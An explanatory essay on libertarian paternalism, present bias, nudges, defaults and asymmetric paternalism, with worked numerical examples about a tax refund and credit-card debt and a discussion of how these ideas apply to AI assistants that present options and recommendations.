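# Libertarian paternalism and choice architecture as a template for AI assistants

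## Present bias, paternalism and the design of choices

Libertarian paternalism is a position in behavioural economics and political philosophy. Its defenders hold that employers, governments and others who set out options may steer people towards what serves them better, so long as every option stays open and takes little effort or money to choose. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced it under that name in 2003. Its best-known use is in retirement saving, where employers enrol new staff in a pension plan and let them leave it.

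The same idea now comes up for conversational assistants, AI systems that answer requests in ordinary language and may also act for the user. Someone who asks an assistant which phone plan to take, or what to do with a windfall, gets a few options, ordered and worded in a particular way, and often a recommendation. Sunstein's *Brave New World?* (2024) argues that AI tools he calls choice engines could help consumers overcome poor information and behavioural biases, but warns that self-interested firms could use such tools against consumers. Whether the older template suits assistants depends on a few ideas that economists and philosophers developed without considering chatbots.

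### Paternalism and choice architecture

Paternalism is interfering with or steering a person for their own good when they haven't asked for it. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is the usual example. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented to it, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will make the person better off or promote their interests or values. Because the third condition concerns motive, a legislature that passed the same helmet law only to spare hospitals the expense of head injuries would not be acting paternalistically.

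Dworkin finds the condition about liberty the hardest to state precisely. In one of his cases, a wife hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. She acts for his good and without his consent, but it is unclear whether she limits his liberty. Steering someone's choice raises the same doubt, because the person can still choose differently.

Choice architecture covers which options a person sees, their order and description, and how easy each one is to take. In *Choice Architecture* (2012), Thaler, Sunstein and Balz call whoever creates that setting a choice architect. They imagine a director of food services for a city's schools who discovers that children eat more of the food placed at eye level, or at the beginning or end of the line, than of the food in the middle. She can change what the children eat by rearranging the food, without changing the menu or the prices. Thaler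 and Sunstein call a feature of this kind a nudge when it shifts behaviour predictably and leaves the options and incentives largely unchanged. Most choice architects, they say, don't realise they are playing that role. Examples include a doctor who describes two treatments to a patient and a parent who explains the available schools to a teenager.

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. For example, an idle computer turns on its screen saver after a preset delay. The owner can change the delay, but Thaler and colleagues guess that most people keep the one the machine came with. Similarly, a tax refund goes into a current account by default and stays there, where it is easy to spend.

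### Present bias

Much of the case for steering rests on present bias, a pattern of error that is absent from the ordinary economic account of impatience. Economists usually assume that people discount later payoffs at a constant rate. If δ (delta) is a discount factor of at most 1, a payoff t periods ahead counts for δ^t of its value, so the weights on successive periods are 1, δ, δ², δ³ and so on. Someone with a low δ is impatient but consistent. Waiting one period reduces a payoff's value by the same proportion whenever the wait occurs, so their ranking of two dated payoffs never depends on the day they consider it.

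People do not seem to behave this way. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, describe a choice between seven hours of an unpleasant task on April 1 and eight hours of it on April 15. They suggest that on February 1 virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that when April 1 came most of us would put the work off. They offer this as something readers will recognise in themselves, not as data. They call such preferences present-biased, meaning that people comparing two future moments give the earlier one more relative weight as it gets closer.

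The standard model adds a single number to ordinary discounting. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, took it from a 1968 paper by Phelps and Pollak on altruism between generations and applied it to conflicts within one person, and O'Donoghue and Rabin use the same form. A payoff now keeps its full value. A payoff t periods ahead is worth β·δ^t of its value, where β (beta) lies between 0 and 1. If u₀ is the payoff now and u₁, u₂ and so on are the later ones, their total value from today's standpoint is

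U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The weights are therefore 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³. Value drops by a factor of βδ from now to the next period, but only by δ from each later period to the one after it. When β is 1, the model becomes ordinary discounting. Laibson calls the scheme quasi-hyperbolic because it imitates, in discrete steps, the hyperbola-like discount curves that psychologists had found in animals and people.

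The reversals happen because β reduces the value of future rewards but not immediate ones. Suppose a person can take a smaller reward x or wait one more period for a larger reward y. While both rewards are in the future, β multiplies both and cancels out, so the person prefers to wait if δy is greater than x. Once x is available, β multiplies only y, so the person waits only if βδy is greater than x. Whenever x lies between βδy and δy, the person plans to wait and then does not, even if they have learned nothing new. Laibson gives the example of a saver who wants to begin an aggressive savings plan next year but, when next year comes, would like to postpone the sacrifice by another year.

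### Sam's refund

Sam has a tax refund of $1,000 and owes $1,000 on a credit card that charges 24% a year. Sam can spend the refund or use it to repay the card. Repaying saves Sam from owing $1,240 in a year, assuming simple interest. (Monthly compounding makes it $1,268, which doesn't change the result of the comparison.) Let β be 0.7 and δ be 1, so that Sam has no long-run impatience. O'Donoghue and Rabin also set δ to 1, for simplicity. Suppose that each dollar Sam spends brings a dollar's worth of enjoyment immediately.

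On the day the refund arrives, spending is worth 1,000 to Sam and repaying is worth 0.7 × 1,240 = 868, so Sam spends. A month earlier, both outcomes were in the future and β applied to both, so Sam compared 0.7 × 1,000 = 700 with 868 and planned to repay.

Kim has the same refund and the same debt as Sam, but has no present bias and a δ of 0.7 a year. On the day, Kim's figures are identical to Sam's. A month earlier, the extra month of discounting makes both figures about 3% smaller, so their order stays the same.

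| | A month before | On the day |
|---|---|---|
| Sam (β = 0.7, δ = 1) | spend 700, repay 868: plans to repay | spend 1,000, repay 868: spends |
| Kim (β = 1, δ = 0.7 a year) | spend 971, repay 843: plans to spend | spend 1,000, repay 868: spends |

Anyone who saw only the day of the refund could not tell Kim and Sam apart. Kim is impatient and acts as planned, whereas Sam has abandoned an earlier plan. Which of Sam's two judgements should count is a question for later.

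With a β of 0.7, Sam is much more present-biased than the average participant in a money experiment, but not an extreme case. On the day, Sam repays if β is above about 0.81 (1,000 ÷ 1,240). Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled published estimates and corrected for selective reporting of results. Their average β for money is 0.938, at which repaying would be worth 1,163 and Sam would repay. For other rewards the average is 0.750, at which repaying would be worth 930 and Sam would spend. The second figure is arguably the better match, since by repaying Sam gives up whatever the money would have bought, but its confidence interval, 0.643 to 0.857, includes values at which Sam would repay. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) covers 220 estimates from 28 articles on experiments in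 which participants divide a sum between an earlier and a later date. It also finds present bias on average, with large differences between studies.

One field experiment comes close to Sam's situation. *Time-Inconsistency and Saving* describes low-income tax filers who could put their refund into an account that they could not readily draw on. According to *Time Inconsistency and Saving among Low-Income Tax Filers in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, the researchers offered filers money for saving the refund, or committing to save it, for eight months. Filers favoured early payment much more strongly when they decided on the spot than when they decided in advance, as the model predicts. The researchers estimate β at 0.34 and δ at 1.08 over the eight months, so a dollar eight months away counted for about 37 cents against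 a dollar today. This is a very strong bias, but the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. A δ above 1 oddly implies that people prefer to get a dollar later rather than earlier once neither date is immediate, and an unexpected bill can make even someone without present bias abandon a plan to save.

A much milder bias can still cost Sam a lot if the decision recurs every month. At 2% a month, delaying repayment by a month turns a $1,000 payment into $1,020. With β at 0.938, the average for money, that later payment feels like only $957 today, so Sam waits, intending to pay next month. The next month, Sam makes the same calculation and waits again. After a year the debt is $1,268, although Sam never decided to delay repayment for a year.

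In this version, Sam's mistake is partly a bad forecast. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish naive people, who believe their future selves will share today's preferences, from sophisticated people, who know they will not. They show that when the burden of acting is immediate and the reward comes later, even a tiny present bias can severely harm a naive person, while a sophisticated one loses little. A sophisticated person also has a reason to restrict their own future choices. Laibson sees pensions, houses and other assets that are hard to turn into cash partly as ways to do this, and a sophisticated Sam might arrange weeks ahead for the refund to go straight to the card company. Real people seem to be partly naive and partly sophisticated. O'Donoghue and Rabin point to people who join alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs to restrain themselves, but also to smokers who keep predicting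 that they will have the willpower to stop tomorrow.

### Internalities

An internality is a cost that people impose on their future selves and neglect when they choose. The word plays on "externality", economists' term for a cost that falls on somebody else, such as smoke from a factory. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) describes it as a "within-person externality" and gives the example of a workaholic who gives too little weight to what habitual extra hours do to life with family and friends. As home life gets worse, work becomes relatively more attractive, and the workaholic spends even more time on it.

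They also recount an earlier laboratory version, in which seventeen people had ten minutes to earn two cents per press on either of two keys. The wait after pressing key 1 was always two seconds shorter than after key 2, but both waits grew longer the more often the person had pressed key 1 in the last ten choices. The best strategy was to press key 2 every time, but nobody did. All but one pressed key 1 more often than key 2, and over 40% pressed it at least nine times in ten, although always pressing it earned only 67% of what the best strategy would have paid.

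Present bias is only one of several sources of internalities. The people at the keys were not told how the waits worked, so ignorance may account for much of what they did. A cardholder who has never looked up the interest rate may likewise run up a debt without being present-biased. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help, because information can remedy ignorance but may do little for temptation. Information may not always be enough to remedy ignorance either. In their own experiments, Herrnstein and colleagues found that explicit instructions on how to earn the most only partly corrected people's choices.

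In *Regulating Internalities*, Allcott and Sunstein (2015) model an action as having a true value v, which a bias b distorts. The person takes the action whenever its perceived value, d = v − b, exceeds its price. In the case of Sam's refund, the action is repaying, and its price is the $1,000 of spending that Sam gives up. If the judgement Sam made a month earlier is the sound one, v is 1,240, b is 372 and d is 868. Repaying is worth more than it costs, but on the day it seems to Sam to be worth less, so Sam spends the money and ends up 240 worse off.

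### How an assistant's answer comes about

Sam now asks an assistant what to do with the money. Several parties shape the reply, most of them before Sam types anything. A developer has trained a language model on a very large body of text until it could predict well what comes next, and then on sample answers and ratings of its own answers. This later training largely fixes the model's habits, such as how cautious it is and how readily it recommends one option over another. The model receives Sam's question as part of a longer text, which may open with standing instructions from the developer and from an operator, the company that has built the model into its own product (a bank's app, say). Sam usually sees neither set of instructions. The text may also include web search results and, if the assistant has a memory, notes from earlier conversations. The model generates its reply a fragment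 at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same question can bring different answers. Sam influences the reply only through the wording of the request and whatever the memory holds. If Sam told the assistant a month ago about the plan to repay the card, and the memory kept it, the plan can affect the answer. Otherwise, the only information the model has from Sam is what Sam writes on the day the refund arrives.

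## The argument for libertarian paternalism

If Sam gives no instructions, the bank that receives the refund still has to put the money somewhere. It could leave it in the current account or send it to the credit card, and its choice will partly determine what happens to the debt. Thaler and Sunstein based their defence of steering on situations like this one. They set it out in 2003 in a five-page essay for economists and a much longer article for lawyers, and again in 2008 in *Nudge*, a popular book that they revised in 2021 as its "final edition".

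In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) argue that economists are hostile to paternalism because they falsely assume that people always, or nearly always, choose what is best for themselves. They argue that economists also mistakenly believe that someone who arranges choices for others can avoid being paternalistic, and that paternalism always involves coercion.

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, define paternalism more broadly than Dworkin does. They call a policy paternalistic if whoever selects it aims to influence people's choices in a way that makes those people better off. Such a policy need not interfere with anyone's liberty, and it counts as paternalistic whether or not people consent to it. A health department that prints a leaflet about smoking for smokers' own good is acting paternalistically. Sunstein and Thaler therefore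 ask readers to treat the word as a description, not a reproach. The broad definition makes their position easier to accept than its name suggests, but it also means that we can learn little from a harmless example of their kind of paternalism about the interference Dworkin had in mind.

### What counts as a nudge

*Nudge* supplies the definition that later writers usually start from. A nudge is an aspect of choice architecture that changes behaviour "in a predictable way" without forbidding any options or significantly changing people's economic incentives, and it must be "easy and cheap to avoid". An arrangement that has no effect, or whose effects nobody could foresee, is therefore not a nudge. The Cato Institute's *some noodging about nudging* imagines a newcomer asking what tools this definition leaves. They are mostly defaults, order, wording and prominence.

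| Case | Are the options and prices the same? | What does it take to avoid? | Is it a nudge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer enrols staff in a pension plan unless they decline | Yes | Returning a form | Yes |
| A warning label on a sugary drink | Yes | Ignoring it | Yes |
| A small tax on the drink | No, the price goes up | Buying something else | No, unless the tax is negligible |
| A ban on the drink | No, an option disappears | Breaking the law | No |
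| A plain argument for drinking less sugar | Yes | Disagreeing | Disputed |
| A default that takes a forty-minute form to refuse | Yes, on paper | Forty minutes | No |

The tax is hard to classify because "significantly" is vague. A one-cent tax barely changes what a bottle costs. If sales fall anyway, perhaps because buyers take the tax as a warning, the tax works much like the label. Sunstein and Thaler treat freedom to refuse as a matter of degree. A law that makes drivers wear seat belts is not libertarian if the police enforce it with a large fine, even though a determined driver can pay the fine and go without. As the expected fine approaches zero, the law approaches libertarianism. Time spent refusing can also deter people. To someone who values an hour at $30, having to fill out a forty-minute form to refuse is like paying a $20 fine. The final edition of *Nudge* uses the word "sludge"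 for friction that keeps people from something that would serve them.

Writers disagree about whether a plain argument counts as a nudge. Sunstein counts warnings and the disclosure of information as nudges, which leaves little reason to exclude a short argument. The bioethicist Yashar Saghai, in *Salvaging the concept of nudge* (2013), excludes persuasion because people who are persuaded by an argument have willingly accepted its reasons. He keeps "nudge" for influences that work through what he calls shallow cognitive processes, which are fast, take little effort and stop short of full deliberation. The narrower usage is more helpful for ethics, since few people object when someone gives them reasons.

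Whether something counts as a nudge does not depend on its purpose. A supermarket that puts sweets beside the till nudges its customers to increase its own profits. Public bodies also nudge for reasons other than the good of the person choosing. In one of Saghai's examples, Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for older people, supplies the generic version of a drug unless the patient opts for the brand name. He regards this as a nudge meant mainly to contain costs, so paternalism alone could not justify it. Libertarian paternalism justifies only nudges that aim at the good of the people they influence, as those people would judge it themselves.

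### The premises

Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. People make predictable errors, so what they choose is not always what serves them best.
2. Some choice architecture is unavoidable, and it affects what people choose.
3. The choice architect can often tell which option would serve people better.
4. If leaving is easy and cheap, people keep their freedom of choice.

Therefore choice architects may steer people towards what is better for them, and often should.

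There is a lot of evidence for predictable errors besides present bias. Thaler and Sunstein describe a study in which employees brought in their latest pension statements and compared three unlabelled investment portfolios by the retirement incomes they would probably produce. One portfolio was the employee's own, and the other two matched the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one. Apparently people gain little, even by their own standards, from picking portfolios for themselves. It doesn't follow that their employer would pick better. To do that, the employer would have to know something about their welfare that their choices don't reveal, which is much harder to establish.

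Sunstein defends the "often should" in a later essay on the ethics of nudging, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Nudging and Choice Architecture*. He argues that ethics requires a good deal of nudging if welfare is our guide. He thinks the same is true if autonomy is our guide, partly because some nudges let people save their limited time and attention for what concerns them most. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, a paper on AI systems that help people make decisions, asks whether a government that is obliged to nudge people towards some good result is also obliged to use more coercive policies for the same end. Unless the answer is often no, nudges have no special standing among the tools of policy. They could have that standing because they are easy to opt out of, since a ban or a heavy fine may aim at the same good.

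### Can a choice architect avoid steering?

Sunstein and Thaler use an earlier version of the school-food example to argue that influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria director has to put the food in some order. She could choose the order she thinks will make her customers best off, choose at random, choose whatever will make them as obese as possible, or give them what they would choose on their own. Nobody would defend making people obese, and Sunstein and Thaler expect few people to favor choosing at random. They argue that the last option, though it sounds the most respectful, fails when customers have no settled preference apart from the order. If people take fruit when fruit comes first and cake when cake comes first, the director has no prior choice to respect.

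In other cases a planner can easily follow people's wishes. When a change in tax law let employees pay for parking out of untaxed income, the University of Chicago had to decide whether to switch staff to the new arrangement automatically or only on request. Everyone seemed to prefer the cheaper option, so the university could make it the default. Sunstein and Thaler think retirement saving is different, since few households have the knowledge or inclination to work out how much they ought to save. They also cite a study that asked people what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying on the road, giving some a starting figure of £25 and others £75. For one reduction in risk, the £25 group said it would pay at most £149 and the £75 group said it would pay at least £232, so it is hard to say what these people "really" wanted to pay.

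Sunstein and Thaler argue that an employer who sets no default and requires every new employee to tick yes or no is still choosing an arrangement, one that affects enrolment and forces a decision on people who would rather not make one. A planner who only provides information also influences the choice, because the information has to be presented in some format, and the format can affect what people choose. In another pension study, participants put about 40% of their money into shares when they saw the spread of one-year returns, and 90% when they saw the spread of thirty-year returns, although the researchers had derived the thirty-year figures from the annual ones.

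Sunstein has since widened the claim. According to the abstract in The Living Library, nature, the weather, customs and traditions all nudge people. In a passage Koralus quotes from *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), Sunstein includes steep hills and full moons in choice architecture, and grants that no human being may be responsible for it. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2015), he uses the same idea to answer critics who fear that nudging threatens human agency. He argues that people always exercise their agency within some choice architecture, so its presence can't take that agency away.

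Hardly anyone denies that surroundings affect choices, but the argument for libertarian paternalism requires more than that. Thaler and Sunstein define paternalism by its goal, but when they call it unavoidable they mean paternalism "in the form of effects on individual choices". A hill affects where people walk, though it has no goal. A cafeteria director who arranges the food at random affects what her customers eat without steering them toward any particular food.

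In a 2010 essay, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch held that it matters whether someone has intentionally shaped a choice. In a passage quoted in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018), they find something paternalistic, and not merely kind, in policies designed to benefit people by taking advantage of their psychological foibles. Another philosopher, Till Grüne-Yanoff, argued in 2012 that libertarian paternalism limits people's freedom without justifying the limits in terms that liberals can accept. If he is right, the need for some arrangement of options does not excuse using that arrangement to steer people.

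According to Koralus, Sunstein answers by rejecting the distinction between acting and failing to act, which Sunstein calls "possibly incoherent". On this view, a cafeteria director who knows how the order of the food affects what customers choose, but draws lots anyway, is as responsible for the result as one who puts the fruit first. Koralus replies that a government cannot reason like this. Whatever we think about individual morality, he argues, a liberal state has to leave people free to do many things that it may not do itself, and only a totalitarian state could ignore the difference between what it does and what it allows. That seems right about governments, but it gives less support to criticism of the cafeteria director, who has to put something first and knows what effect it will have. It would be odd to let her decide by lot but not by considering her customers' health.

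Koralus also objects on empirical grounds that rewording changes choices less easily than popular books on irrationality can suggest. He says researchers have had to work hard to find framing effects that are both systematic and large, and that one of the best known, the tendency to value things more once we own them, diminishes as people gain experience of trading. For many choices, then, a large set of objectively equivalent framings would give roughly the same results on average. A choice architect who picks any of these steers nobody. If she instead picks a wording that works better, she has decided to steer people and can't claim that it was unavoidable.

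This is a good objection to much deliberate wording, and it shows that steering is often avoidable. It has less force against defaults, because an employee who does nothing must end up either in the pension plan or out of it, and the choice of default affects enrolment. Requiring an answer avoids the default, but Koralus concedes that people don't have the attention to answer every such question, and that the order of the answers may still favour one of them. His remaining complaint is about vocabulary. Urban planning is not inevitable just because people live in cities, and many old cities grew gradually without a planner. We could stretch the word "planning" to cover them, much as Sunstein stretches "choice architecture" to cover moonlight, but this would not settle whether a city should hire a planner.

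Thaler and Sunstein also defend interventions that a planner could avoid, under the heading "Beyond the Inevitable". The cafeteria director, having put the fruit before the desserts, could move the desserts to another part of the room, so that diners have to get up again for one. She might do this because some diners would eat a dessert placed in front of them but would resist it with a little help. Sunstein and Thaler suggest that an employer could likewise make staff wait, and perhaps consult an adviser, before leaving the pension plan. They also recommend Save More Tomorrow, a scheme in which employees agree in advance to save part of each future pay rise. Since employees sign up for it themselves, it would hardly count as paternalism under Dworkin's consent condition. Moving the desserts and imposing a waiting period would count, and the defence of both has to rest on their benefits and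 on people remaining free to choose otherwise.

### Does a cheap exit keep people free?

In 2003 Sunstein and Thaler took a broad view of what counts as leaving people free to opt out. One of their examples is a model law under which employers need a good reason to dismiss anyone. Employer and employee can agree to waive this protection only if the employer promises severance pay of a month's salary for every year worked. Another is the American rule that employees may agree to work more than forty hours a week only at one and a half times the normal rate. Sunstein and Thaler admit that the severance rule is less libertarian than it might be, but hold that both rules respect freedom of choice. Neither rule would pass the later test that a nudge be easy and cheap to avoid. Even in *Nudge*, as Saghai notes, Thaler and Sunstein admit they have no clear definition of "easily avoided".

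In *Libertarian Paternalism Is an Oxymoron*, his 2005 reply to their article, the law professor Gregory Mitchell objects that a planner who must select some starting point could aim at liberty instead of welfare, and that a libertarian would want this. Sunstein and Thaler had anticipated a similar objection in a footnote, where they accept that a more robust libertarianism would try to minimise influences on choice, but reply that such influences are often impossible to avoid. This reply depends on the inevitability argument, so it covers the bank that has to put Sam's refund somewhere, but not the employer who adds a compulsory talk with an adviser. They also argue, without relying on inevitability, that the chance to say no protects people from confused or ill-motivated planners. Part of the dispute is over who may use the word "libertarian", but Thaler and Sunstein are surely right that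 a default that is easy to opt out of leaves people freer than a ban.

The value of an easy exit is less clear for the people whom the nudge moves. Suppose the bank sends Sam's refund to the credit card unless Sam taps a button. That day, Sam values spending the money $132 more than repaying the debt, and would put up with any inconvenience that feels smaller than that. A tap takes almost no effort, and even the forty-minute form would use only $20 of Sam's time at $30 an hour. If the default does keep the money on the card, the effort of opting out isn't the reason. Sam may not have noticed the button, or may have taken the default as the bank's advice. An easy exit therefore does not show that Sam was able to resist the default.

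Hausman and Welch warn that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing" (quoted in Gingerich 2015). They think that, to the extent that nudges are attempts to undermine a person's control over her own deliberation, nudges are on the face of it as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as open coercion. Sunstein replies that people keep their full agency because nudges do not compromise freedom of choice. But this assumes that freedom of choice consists in having the options, which Hausman and Welch dispute.

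Saghai has a better reply, though it excludes some of the influences that Thaler and Sunstein call nudges. He thinks an influence preserves freedom of choice only if it doesn't reduce the person's options and is easy to resist, so that they could effortlessly oppose the pressure if they did not want to do what it pushes them towards. He qualified the first condition after the philosopher Alan Wertheimer objected that removing unimportant options may help people to deliberate. Saghai (2013), in *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, agrees that freedom might increase with fewer brands of toothpaste, but not with fewer universities, because each university leads to further choices.

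According to Saghai, people can resist an influence if they can detect a conflict between their goals and what they are about to do, and can hold back the response. Detecting the conflict need not involve conscious thought. He compares it to cycling on autopilot and suddenly noticing an unusual problem on the road. An influence is easy to resist so long as neither it nor the circumstances weaken these two abilities or make them much harder to use. People differ in what they can resist, so for public policy Saghai adopts a standard from earlier writers, based on how the average person would predictably react. A nudge can meet that standard and still control someone who is unusually susceptible to it.

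An influence can be easy to opt out of but hard to resist. Saghai discusses an experiment in which an investigator suggested to participants that they had liked or loved asparagus the first time they tried it. Those who formed this false memory later reported liking asparagus more and being willing to pay more for it. Opting out would have been no burden to any of them. One commentator, Luc Bovens, thinks they could also have easily recognised the pressure. Saghai disagrees, because the researchers had presented their questionnaires as part of a study of food preferences and personality to keep participants from suspecting any attempt to influence their tastes. Whether using such methods is manipulation is a separate question. The forty-minute form presents the opposite problem, because people may see exactly what it is for and still find it burdensome to refuse.

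Saghai explains how an influence can be both effective and easy to resist by looking at what people wanted beforehand. If a nudge goes against a firm preference, the person tends to notice the conflict and can refuse. If it removes an obstacle to something they already wanted, there may be nothing to resist. Both apply to Sam, since a default that repays the card helps with last month's plan and opposes today's wish. Saghai describes a similar case of a smoker who wants a cigarette but would prefer to quit and run a marathon, and he thinks the inner conflict may itself alert the smoker to the influence.

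Saghai's test is least helpful when people had no prior preference. He first set these cases aside, because it makes little sense to ask whether someone could resist an influence "if they did not want to" comply when they had no view on the matter. In his reply to critics, he says that such nudges may or may not be easy to resist. This is awkward for the argument as a whole, because Sunstein and Thaler rely on people without preferences to show that the cafeteria director cannot simply give customers what they would choose. An easy exit does protect people with firm preferences, but the architect could often follow those preferences instead of steering. It gives the least protection to people who have no preference, and they are also the people the architect can least avoid steering.

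Saghai uses the term "prods" for the more controlling influences that fail his test. He thinks public health authorities may use some prods without extra justification when the liberty at stake is of little consequence. They need more justification when a choice does much to shape someone's life. By that standard, a default for a single tax refund needs little defence, but one that directs a person's retirement savings for forty years needs considerably more, even if the same short form cancels either.

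## Asymmetric paternalism and its cost-benefit test

An easy way to opt out leaves people free to refuse a measure, but the measure can still harm them. Sunstein points out that automatic enrolment in a savings plan could do this. Employees who benefit from the plan might have joined anyway, while some of those who lose by it never get round to opting out.

In *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003), Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues proposed asymmetric paternalism as a standard for regulation. A regulation meets their standard if it "creates large benefits for those who make errors" and does little or no harm to people who are fully rational. The group included O'Donoghue and Rabin, whose work on present bias appeared four years earlier.

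Asymmetric paternalism and Thaler and Sunstein's libertarian paternalism often favour the same measures, but for different reasons. A libertarian paternalist asks whether people can easily choose something else, while an asymmetric paternalist asks how much the measure harms people who would have chosen well without it. A default with a simple opt-out can fail the second test if many people overlook the opt-out and end up with something that doesn't suit them. A compulsory three-day wait before a large purchase can pass it, even though buyers can't opt out, if few of them are in a hurry.

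As the title suggests, the argument is meant for readers who distrust regulation. If a measure places almost no burden on careful people, someone who thinks 5% of people err and someone who thinks half do can both support it without settling how rational people are.

### Four kinds of measure

Camerer and colleagues discuss defaults, information, cooling-off periods and limits on choice. People who disagree with a default have to make the effort to opt out, if they notice it. A default they don't notice can do them much more harm. For example, someone who has promised a tax refund to a landlord may miss a rent payment if they don't realise that the bank will send the refund to their credit card by default.

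Providing information seems to burden people less. A statement of a loan's total cost can help borrowers who would have misjudged it, and everyone else can read it in a few seconds. But information can also upset people or change the decisions of those who were already deciding well.

A cooling-off period delays when a decision takes effect or lets people cancel it for a while afterwards. In the United States, for example, a federal rule gives buyers three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales. This helps people who bought under pressure or in a passing mood. A delay can also counteract present bias, because it moves the tempting option into the future.

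Suppose Sam's bank lets Sam put the refund toward the credit card immediately but imposes a month's wait before Sam can spend it. On the day the money arrives, Sam now compares 700 for spending with 868 for repaying, and repays. By the standard of last month's plan, Sam is $240 better off. Kim, who is impatient but not present-biased, still prefers to spend, but spending a month later is worth 971 to Kim instead of 1,000, a loss of $29. If every customer were like Sam or Kim, and the scheme cost nothing to run, it would do more good than harm as long as more than about 11% of customers were like Sam.

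A three-day wait would cost Kim only about $3, and the break-even share would be about 1%. This assumes that three days are enough to stop the spending from feeling immediate. The model has no fixed length for "now", so we can't use it to check this assumption.

A right to cancel after the purchase is probably less effective against present bias. The buyer already has the goods, and returning them takes effort now, while the refund comes later. People who naively expect to return them tomorrow may keep putting it off until the cancellation period ends.

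Limits on choice, such as a cap on interest rates or a ban on a product, can do the most harm to people who make no error, because they can't opt out. *Libertarian Welfarism* (Korobkin, 2009) gives the example of a rule requiring airbags. If the rule must cover every car sold or none, it will harm buyers for whom airbags are not worth the price. Sunstein makes a similar point about bans on incandescent light bulbs. A ban could greatly hurt a few people who have a strong reason to want the bulbs, while sparing many others only a small loss.

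The editors of Cato Unbound, the Cato Institute's online magazine, complain that proposals by Camerer and colleagues, Sunstein and Thaler, and others range "from mild to downright intrusive". The warning is fair, because a ban can pass asymmetric paternalism's cost-benefit test. But libertarian paternalists don't always insist on an opt-out either. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein accepts that people who favour nudges might support mandates and bans if the evidence were very strong, even just to protect people from their own mistakes.

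### The test

Camerer and colleagues express the comparison as a formula. A measure is worthwhile if

p·B − (1 − p)·C − I + ΔΠ > 0

Here p is the share of people who err, B is the average gain to each of them, and C is the average cost to each of the others. I is the cost of putting the measure in place, and ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits, with both spread over everyone affected. Setting the left side to zero gives the break-even share, the smallest p at which the measure pays for itself:

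p = (C + I − ΔΠ) ÷ (B + C)

Suppose an assistant can arrange purchases that the user pays off in instalments. Before it sets one up, it states the total cost and asks the user to confirm. Sunstein counts "are you sure you want to?" queries among the barriers that a moderately paternalistic tool might impose, so the question needs some justification. Say that 30% of users are about to make a mistake and that the question saves each of them $20 on average. It costs each of the others 50 cents' worth of time and irritation, and costs 10 cents per user to provide. If profits don't change, the gain per user is

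0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 0.50 − 0.10 = $5.55

The break-even share is 0.60 ÷ 20.50, or about 3%. We therefore don't need to know p very precisely, because the question is worth asking at any error rate from 10% to 50% of users.

Repeated asking weakens the case. If the assistant keeps asking until the total cost to each careful user reaches $5, the gain falls to $2.40 and the break-even share rises to about 20%. Break reminders, which some laws require of chatbots, can also become more costly with repetition.

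B is an average that also includes people who err but ignore the question. If a mistake costs $20 and the question stops only one in four people who are about to make it, B is $5. Asking one question still gains $1.05 per user, but the version that costs careful users $5 now loses $2.10. Users who have seen the same prompt many times may confirm without reading it, so repetition can lower B while raising C.

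The assumption that profits don't change matters even more. Suppose the whole $20 is fees that a lender would have kept as profit. Preventing the mistakes then costs the lender an average of $6 per user, and the total falls from a gain of $5.55 to a loss of 45 cents. The formula gives a dollar of profit the same weight as a dollar kept by the user, so the users' savings and the lender's losses cancel out, leaving only the small costs of asking. Anyone who thinks that lenders have no claim to profits from their customers' mistakes will want to leave those profits out or give them less weight. If they count in full, the question passes the test only if it prevents some real waste, such as producing things that buyers hardly wanted.

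### What average effects conceal

Researchers often call a nudge successful if it changes average behaviour in the intended direction. To apply the cost-benefit test, they would also need to know whose behaviour changed and what those people lost by changing it. Three groups of researchers have tried to measure this for letters and labels that leave every option open.

*The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2019) studied home energy reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with that of other households. The usual evaluations of these reports leave out what recipients give up to save energy, which might be money, effort or a warm house. According to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, the researchers worked with Central Hudson, a utility in New York State, where about 20,000 households were eligible. The reports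 also included energy-saving tips based on each household's past use.

The utility first sent introductory reports so that people knew what they were valuing. Allcott and Kessler then measured what recipients would pay to keep getting the reports, using a price list, which is a series of choices at different prices. The choices had real consequences, so people did best by answering honestly. Recipients were willing to pay something on average, but Sunstein notes that some would have paid to stop the reports.

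The reports still raised welfare overall, but in a 2015 version of the study, Allcott and Kessler found that the usual method overstated the gains by a factor of 3.7. They estimated that the overstatement for all such reports could total $620 million. They also estimated that sending the reports only to households selected by an algorithm would double the gains.

This is good evidence that evaluators should count recipients' costs, but it is not a pure test of paternalism, since saving energy also reduces pollution that harms other people. Willingness to pay is also an imperfect measure of benefit, because someone may dislike a letter about wasting energy and still be better off for having read it.

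A nudge may harm the people it is supposed to help. Thunström (2019), in *Welfare effects of nudges*, reports an experiment with hypothetical restaurant meals that tested how people felt about calorie counts on a menu. The labels made only people with little self-control over eating feel worse, an effect she calls an emotional tax. In a plain-language summary of her research, Thunström says that the average consumer gained, but that people with low self-control felt bad without changing what they ate.

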